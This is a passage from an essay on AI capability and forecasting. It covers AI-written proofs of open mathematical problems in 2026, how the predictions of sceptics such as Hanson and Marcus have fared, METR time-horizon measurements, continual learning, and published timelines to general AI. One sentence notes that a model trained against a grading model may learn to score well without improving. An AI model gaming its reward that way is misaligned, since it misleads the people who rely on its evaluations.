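A team led by Anders Hansen found the mismatch in the first row by comparing the Navier–Stokes code with the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The description of the vortex above therefore applies to the written proof, and the proof Lean checked may work differently.

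The 722 manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing for about one problem in eleven. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The company says its own audit found the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he thinks that some of the proofs that have no Lean version yet will contain errors,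 possibly serious ones.

None of these results has won a prize. The Clay Institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize.

### Search with a checker, or invention

Trying an enormous number of ideas and having a program reject the bad ones explains only part of these results, because the program helps only if some of the ideas are good. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible moves at each. There are 10^50 possible sequences, whereas the agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 1.3 × 10^11 tokens. They could have searched only a negligible share of the sequences, so their results must have depended mostly on proposing sensible steps.

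Astra solved Erdős problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, which would be very unlikely if success depended on a lucky find. According to OpenAI, the agents had their Navier–Stokes proof before Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean. They therefore seem to have judged which ideas were promising without a complete formal check.

Good proposals may still stay close to what people have written. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes three ways to go beyond the data. Suppose we have measured the temperature at several points along a straight road from west to east. Interpolation estimates the temperature between two of those points, and extrapolation estimates it further along the road. Hyperpolation estimates it in a field to the north, where we have no measurements. Infinitely many temperature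 maps fit the readings from the road, so we need another principle, such as simplicity, to choose one.

Ord connects hyperpolation with creativity in art and science. Riemann's work contains an example. Leonhard Euler studied the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for real numbers s, which lie on a line. Riemann let s be a complex number, which can lie anywhere in a plane. This turned a question about primes into one about the positions of zeros.

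By this standard, the written Navier–Stokes proof looks like extrapolation, since it extends a known technique to a stricter condition. The Yang–Mills result, a proof that the theory behind three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound, also looks like extrapolation because it builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, has no such starting point, and Witten guesses that a solution is far off. An AI system solving it soon would be much better evidence of invention.

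An AI solution to an Erdős problem comes closer. Quanta Magazine reports that it used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Mathematicians often win great praise for connecting two fields in this way, although one could call it interpolation because the branch already existed.

Ord's terms are hard to apply precisely because they depend on which directions we count. Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that when each example consists of hundreds of numbers, almost no new example lies between the old ones. The Riemann proof is even harder to classify. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and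 Alpöge warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). We can't tell whether the proof contains a new kind of idea until somebody understands it.

None of the results that mathematicians have studied and understood clearly required hyperpolation, but very few human proofs require it either. Claim C is the stronger claim that the systems don't apply rules that hold in unfamiliar cases. Every step in a correct proof of an open problem applies such a rule. The verified results are therefore strong evidence against claim C for the systems that produced them, whether or not we call those systems inventive.

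### Where no program can check the answer

Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well. A computer can mark millions of attempts with little compute, and a wrong proof does no harm once the checker has rejected it. Astra solved Erdős problem 548 in only one of three attempts, but Epoch could discard the two failures and keep the proof. If the same model gave legal advice that was right one time in three, a client would have no quick way to tell which advice to follow. If a medical treatment takes ten years to show results, nobody can use them as a reward in next month's training.

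The AI systems have been much less successful at writing proofs people can learn from than at writing valid ones, and Lean can check only validity. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the October manuscripts as AI slop, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

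Some abilities do carry over. The 2025 olympiad proofs were written in ordinary language, and OpenAI's researchers said they had gone beyond clear-cut rewards that can be checked automatically. A second model can also mark answers against a list of criteria, which extends the training to essays or medical questions. But the model being trained may learn to produce answers that score well without getting better at the task.

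Research also requires choosing a question worth answering, and no automatic check exists for that choice. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the October manuscripts were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked.

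## Predictions that current methods would stall, and what they imply for forecasts

Few AI researchers in the 2010s expected a language model to prove open conjectures by 2026. Several sceptics at the time made predictions detailed enough for us to check now. How those predictions turned out is relevant to claim D, because the sceptics doubted that the methods of their time could lead to general intelligence.

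### Hanson's survey of experts

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research until 1993, began an informal survey in 2012. He asked people with 20 years' experience in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, listed their answers and kept adding new ones until 2017. If a subfield covers a share f of the distance in T years and keeps the same speed, the number of years left is

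T/f − T

so 10% in 20 years means another 180 years.

| Subfield | Expert and year | Covered in 20 years | Speeding up? | Years left at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | No | 380 |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not stated | 80 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Yes | Over 1,980 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Yes | 180 |
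| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Yes | 380 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, later did the same calculation for the whole survey and got a median of 372 years from 2020. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares this with a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, whose answers imply only 36 years. Experience explains part of the difference. In the 2016 survey, answers from people with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, while those from the eight people with at least 20 years implied 142.

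The veterans may have been harder to impress, but they were also averaging over a longer period, which included the slow years before deep learning. The formula assumes constant speed. If a subfield has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years while its speed doubled every five years, and the doubling continues, it will cover the other 90% in about 16 years, rather than the 180 years the formula gives.

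The survey contained a hint of this. Nobody Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed any acceleration, but four people who answered between 2014 and 2016 had, and three of them said it had begun within the previous five years. (AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one such answer in its summary, but its table lists all four.)

The sample was also haphazard. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, described the participants as people Hanson "happened to ask about AI progress". Most surveys at the time put human-level AI only 30 or 40 years away, so Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that Hanson might have asked people in unusually slow subfields.

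The subfields have since progressed at very different speeds. Language models now translate, summarise and answer questions about a text well enough that Cardie's estimate of 80 years and Kautz's of 180 look far too long. Mitchell studied analogy, and the ARC puzzles, which closely resemble the problems she worked on, have gone from nearly unsolvable to nearly solved. Dollar's estimate for robotic grasping has held up much better.

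Hanson had not changed his mind by September 2019, when AI Impacts interviewed him for *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that most innovation consists of many small steps, so we should see human-level AI coming long before it arrives. He found AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, impressive, but he thought the same of the best demonstrations from earlier AI booms. He thought that if 70 years of research had brought the field halfway to human-level AI, it was very unlikely to cover the other half in the next five years.

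Hanson's forecast of at least a century hasn't failed, because nobody has built a system that can do everything people can. But his reasoning has held up badly. He said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view, and the transformer is a good candidate, since its advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with scale. An innovation that looks small when it appears can prove to be large once computers are faster.

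### Ten limits and a wall

Gary Marcus made the most detailed sceptical case in *Deep Learning* (2018), where he described ten limits and wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". Nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they describe the systems of 2018 and don't claim that the limits are permanent. He makes the prediction in his explanation of the limits, which goes back to a 1997 experiment.

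Marcus had trained small networks to copy a number, so that 12 gives 12. Each number was in binary, with separate input and output units for 1, 2, 4 and 8. Networks trained only on even numbers copied other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, answering 14 for 15, for example. An even number never uses the unit for 1, so the networks had learned to keep that output off. Extra layers didn't help, and neither did earlier training on odd numbers in a different task. Marcus used results like this to argue that networks break down beyond their training data, and he traced most of the ten limits to the same problem.

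But the even numbers also fit the rule "round down to the nearest even number", which would turn 15 into 14. People prefer copying because they already know what copying is. Current language models, which are much larger than Marcus's networks, have also learned copying from their varied training text, and can continue the pattern correctly after seeing a few even numbers in a prompt. Marcus's networks could not transfer knowledge between tasks in this way.

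Any chatbot can now handle two of his examples. He defined a "schmister" as a sister aged between 10 and 21 and said that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an idea from a definition. He also asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried such questions with deep learning.

Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with other techniques, not abandon it. The first direction he discussed was unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. Next-word prediction is a form of this. He considered such methods useful but not enough, so the success of language models is evidence against his pessimism about how far unsupervised learning would go, but not against pursuing it.

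Other sceptics made similar arguments, which AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) collects without endorsing. Some claim that current methods lack necessary abilities, such as building causal models and using common sense, while others draw on history. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for instance, noted that physicists needed 99 years to detect the gravitational waves Einstein had predicted, and expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. An argument from a missing ability can be wrong about either of the two premises AI Impacts identifies: that human-level intelligence requires the ability, and that current methods can't produce it.

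In an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, Ernest Davis of New York University, who often writes with Marcus, said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 50 years. His reason was that the field wasn't working on meaning or common sense, and he thought these problems would take decades even if it changed direction. But he said he would be impressed by a program that could read a simple story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it. Current models routinely answer questions about simple stories, without the change of direction he thought necessary.

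### The argument from incentives

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2019 that forecasts of general AI arriving soon were a kind of scam, driven by money and status. She wrote that people who promise quick results attract funding, and cited Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that his team could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later put more than €1 billion into the project, which many people considered a failure by 2013. She also thought that AI researchers tended to dismiss critics such as Marcus for their manner, or for offering no alternative, instead of answering their arguments.

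Readers objected that researchers also had incentives to make long forecasts. Those who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had good reason to play down their hopes, and Hinton, LeCun and other leaders of the field were saying at the time that general intelligence was far off. One critic said somebody could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long forecasts. Others thought "scam" implied deliberate deception, which Taylor had not shown.

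Six years later, a commenter who had worked in applied machine learning and shared some of Taylor's concerns admitted to having been much too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The enthusiasts of 2019 had been right that people underrated AI. Although this concession concerns only AI's usefulness, it shows why arguing from motives is weak, since a person with a financial interest in a forecast can still be right. Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected general intelligence within ten years, which would be by 2029.

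### How the limits have fared

The table compares six of the limits with the evidence from 2026. The last limit comes from Marcus's complaint that deep learning assumes a stable world.

| Limit | What sceptics wrote in 2018 and 2019 | Evidence by 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hunger | Deep learning needs thousands to billions of examples and can't learn from a definition | Models use a new word after one definition, but their training still takes trillions of tokens | Shrank |
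| Transfer | A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when the paddle moved | GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of games it had not seen | Fell for simple games |
| Causality | Networks can't inherently tell causation from correlation | Astra tests its predictions by acting, but a network that predicted orbits missed the law of gravity until researchers restricted what it could see | Shrank |
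| Open-ended inference | No system combines a text with background knowledge at anything like human accuracy | The best models beat people on short questions about everyday situations | Fell for short texts |
| Reliability | Answers are often good but "cannot be fully trusted" | Models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks much shorter than those they complete half the time | Stands |
| A changing world | Deep learning works best when the rules never change, as in Go | A released model's parameters stay fixed, so what it learns on the job lasts only in its notes | Stands |

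"Fell" means that the 2018 examples no longer work, but a sceptic can usually find harder ones. In 2018, Marcus cited a test in which adding one irrelevant sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of 16 systems from 75% to 36%. The kiwi problem of 2024 exposed the same weakness in much more capable models.

Sceptics may also grade their own predictions generously. In 2022, Marcus repeated the claim about a wall in a more famous article. In 2024, he reviewed that article in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, marking most of its statements "still true" and judging it "right on the money". He granted immense progress, but not on the obstacles he had described. He also wrote that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

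Predictions with a date are easier to check. *My AI Predictions for 2027* says AI will still be unable to write good books, or to drive well enough that a car's owner never has to. It also says AI won't produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". The mathematical results of 2026 make this last prediction look doubtful, unless all of them count as accidents.

### Reliability on long tasks

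METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

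The 80% horizon is much shorter. When METR announced its results for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. We can compare this with a system that makes slips at a constant rate, like the simple model of the Tower of Hanoi. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

This equals 80% when t is 0.32h, which would be 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured figure is 27 minutes, less than a third of that, so slips that add up over time can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.5 also failed some short tasks, probably because they contained a step it couldn't do or an instruction it misread.

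In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, was doubling every 4.2 months. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is about 11 times as long as its 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If that rate continues, models will take about 14 months to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 80% of the time. By this measure, unreliability delays progress but doesn't stop it, though an 80% success rate would still be far too low for a pilot or a pharmacist.

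METR's tasks have clear goals that software can usually check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on less clearly defined work. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

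Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. But we would expect this failure if models improve fastest where a program can check the answer.

### Learning that lasts

Language models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as they work. A new employee makes far fewer mistakes after six months than in the first week, but a language model starts each conversation with the same parameters. It can read notes from earlier conversations, and its developer may train a new version a few months later.

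Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* treats such gaps as the main reason companies don't get more value from AI. Patel is unconvinced by the usual explanation that firms are slow to adopt any new technology, and quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who observes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost immediately. A system with human abilities should be able to do the same.

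In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that more training of the usual kind won't give models the ability to learn continually. Imitation learning trains a network to copy what somebody else does, such as by predicting the next word of human text. A person's brain changes over weeks of studying a new subject. A trained network copying that person has fixed parameters, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in the temporary activity it computes while reading.

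Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. Then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask it to develop the subject further. He predicts that it would fail, for these reasons:

1. The concepts build on each other. To understand eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning), you first have to understand matrices and how to multiply them.
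2. Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. A model with a fixed number of layers can therefore take only a fixed number of steps before it must produce a token.
3. For the next token it starts again with the same parameters, so the textbook is as unfamiliar as before.
4. Its own notes don't solve the problem, because they are just more pages of a textbook it can't understand.

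A commenter disagreed with the last step of the argument, saying that written reasoning removes the limit on the number of computational steps. A model can put the result of its deepest layers into words, and its early layers can take those words as input when it computes the next token. The commenter added that the model might also learn, through reinforcement learning, to write explanations that suit it better than any textbook. Byrnes answered that good textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no explanation could teach eigenvectors to such a model in one pass.

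Nobody has run the experiment. Models have learned the rules of new games from their own notes, but a small game has far fewer layers of new concepts than linear algebra. A practical test might use a theory that mathematicians developed after a model's training ended, although the theory would still rest on older mathematics that the model knows.

Byrnes says his argument doesn't show that language models can't reach superintelligence, because it applies to a model with fixed parameters, and engineers can change the parameters. Another commenter pointed to work by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to a language model's parameters. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't think it was the kind of learning he meant. He also allows that a program that keeps collecting data and retraining a model might work, but says the learning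 would then come from the retraining rather than the imitation.

### Does a missing method make general intelligence distant?

Even if Byrnes is right, claim D does not follow directly from claim C. A system without continual learning might already know enough to automate much of AI research, as the first commenter argued, or somebody might soon find the missing method. The same applies to LeCun's case against language models, because he proposes replacing them with another deep network, which other laboratories could adopt if it worked.

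How soon people find the missing ideas depends partly on how many there are. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have found only a few. He also says that new successes on familiar kinds of task are poor evidence of success on truly new ones.

His opponent in that debate, Abram Demski, replies that the laboratories have already changed their training methods twice when they needed to. A model that only imitates text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022, raised that limit to what people can recognise as good. Training on answers a computer can check raised it again in 2024. Sceptics can keep naming obstacles, and Demski accepts that unforeseen ones will turn up,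 but he argues that researchers who fail to overcome one can try again.

Demski also doubts that models will always need so much data. In a contest called BabyLM, researchers trained transformers on about as much language as a child hears. With some changes to the design and more passes through the same text, the models reached roughly the level of GPT-2, which was trained on far more text. They still fell far short of a child's understanding.

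In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to put dates on the search for a new method. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't become general intelligence. He then uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which says that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is

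T / (T + t)

In 2026, transformers were nine years old and modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, was 16. The table applies the formula to both ages.

| Next advance as important as | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | About 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander concludes that someone who expects a new paradigm should still give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about when people who trust language models expect general intelligence. A new method would spread faster than the transformer did, because the laboratories already have the computers to scale it up.

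This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that "we need a new paradigm" means "not in our lifetime". But the formula also gives the last column, which Alexander leaves out and which supports the sceptics: a 25% chance that the next advance as important as deep learning is more than 48 years away. His own list of landmarks has none between the multi-layer network, which he dates to 1967, and 2010. In 1977, the rule would have given even odds of another landmark by 1987.

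A new paradigm might also fail to deliver general intelligence. If the next one has a one in three chance of succeeding, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 8%. Benson-Tilsen would probably put it lower, since he thinks several ideas are missing.

Alexander partly allows for the risk that new ideas get harder to find, but he expects the growing number of researchers, and later AI systems, to make up for it. He also thinks that if language models stopped improving, the laboratories would try alternatives they already know about and resume progress within months. But the laboratories have never had to replace the transformer, so the rapid switch he predicts is untested.

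The argument that progress must level off would hardly change if it were made a few days earlier or later. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that no exponential trend can continue forever, but this does not show when the trend will end. Marcus's prediction of a wall had the same problem.

### How the dispute enters forecasts

The policy researcher Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, recalls in a newsletter post that "long timelines" once meant very advanced AI was unlikely within about 30 years. Patel, who stresses what current models can't do, expects general intelligence in "the next decade or two". Many people now considered cautious would have seemed optimistic in 2019.

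Published forecasts still differ by more than 20 years, partly because they are about different events.

| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
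| Metaculus, a public forecasting site (July 2026) | "First general AI system", which must pass several tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general AI", which must pass an easier set of tests | August 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (2025) | General intelligence | End of 2028 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median date for general intelligence, but only on the condition that it arrives this century. The median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing that it exists by 2100. Someone who held both median views would give it a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so their median without that condition would be later.

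The milestone also covers every occupation, so AI that outperformed nearly all accountants, programmers and lawyers but not the best tenth of therapists would not yet meet it. A missing ability that affects only a few occupations can delay the milestone by decades. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project cares most about the abilities that would speed up AI research itself. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. He later said that their timelines already extended past 2027 at that point and had since become "a bit longer still", according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025). In April 2026, their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the doubling time of METR's horizons at 4 to 4.5 months.

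A forecast based on that trend is very sensitive to the assumed doubling time and the required reliability. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. Starting from March 2026, that would take until mid-2028 with a doubling time of four months, or until spring 2030 with the seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds more than a year in either case. The ability to complete long software tasks also may not help with choosing research questions, where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial fell short.

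The two groups could both be right about current systems and still disagree about dates. An AI that automates most of AI research but lacks some human abilities would count as a milestone for the AI Futures Project but not for the institute's panel. The panel's milestone would follow within a few years if such a system could find the missing methods quickly, but it could take decades if those methods depend on ideas that are hard to find or on slow real-world experiments.

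Demski acknowledged that the evidence does little to settle this. His median forecast for superintelligence changed with whom he had last talked to, from decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen to less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo.
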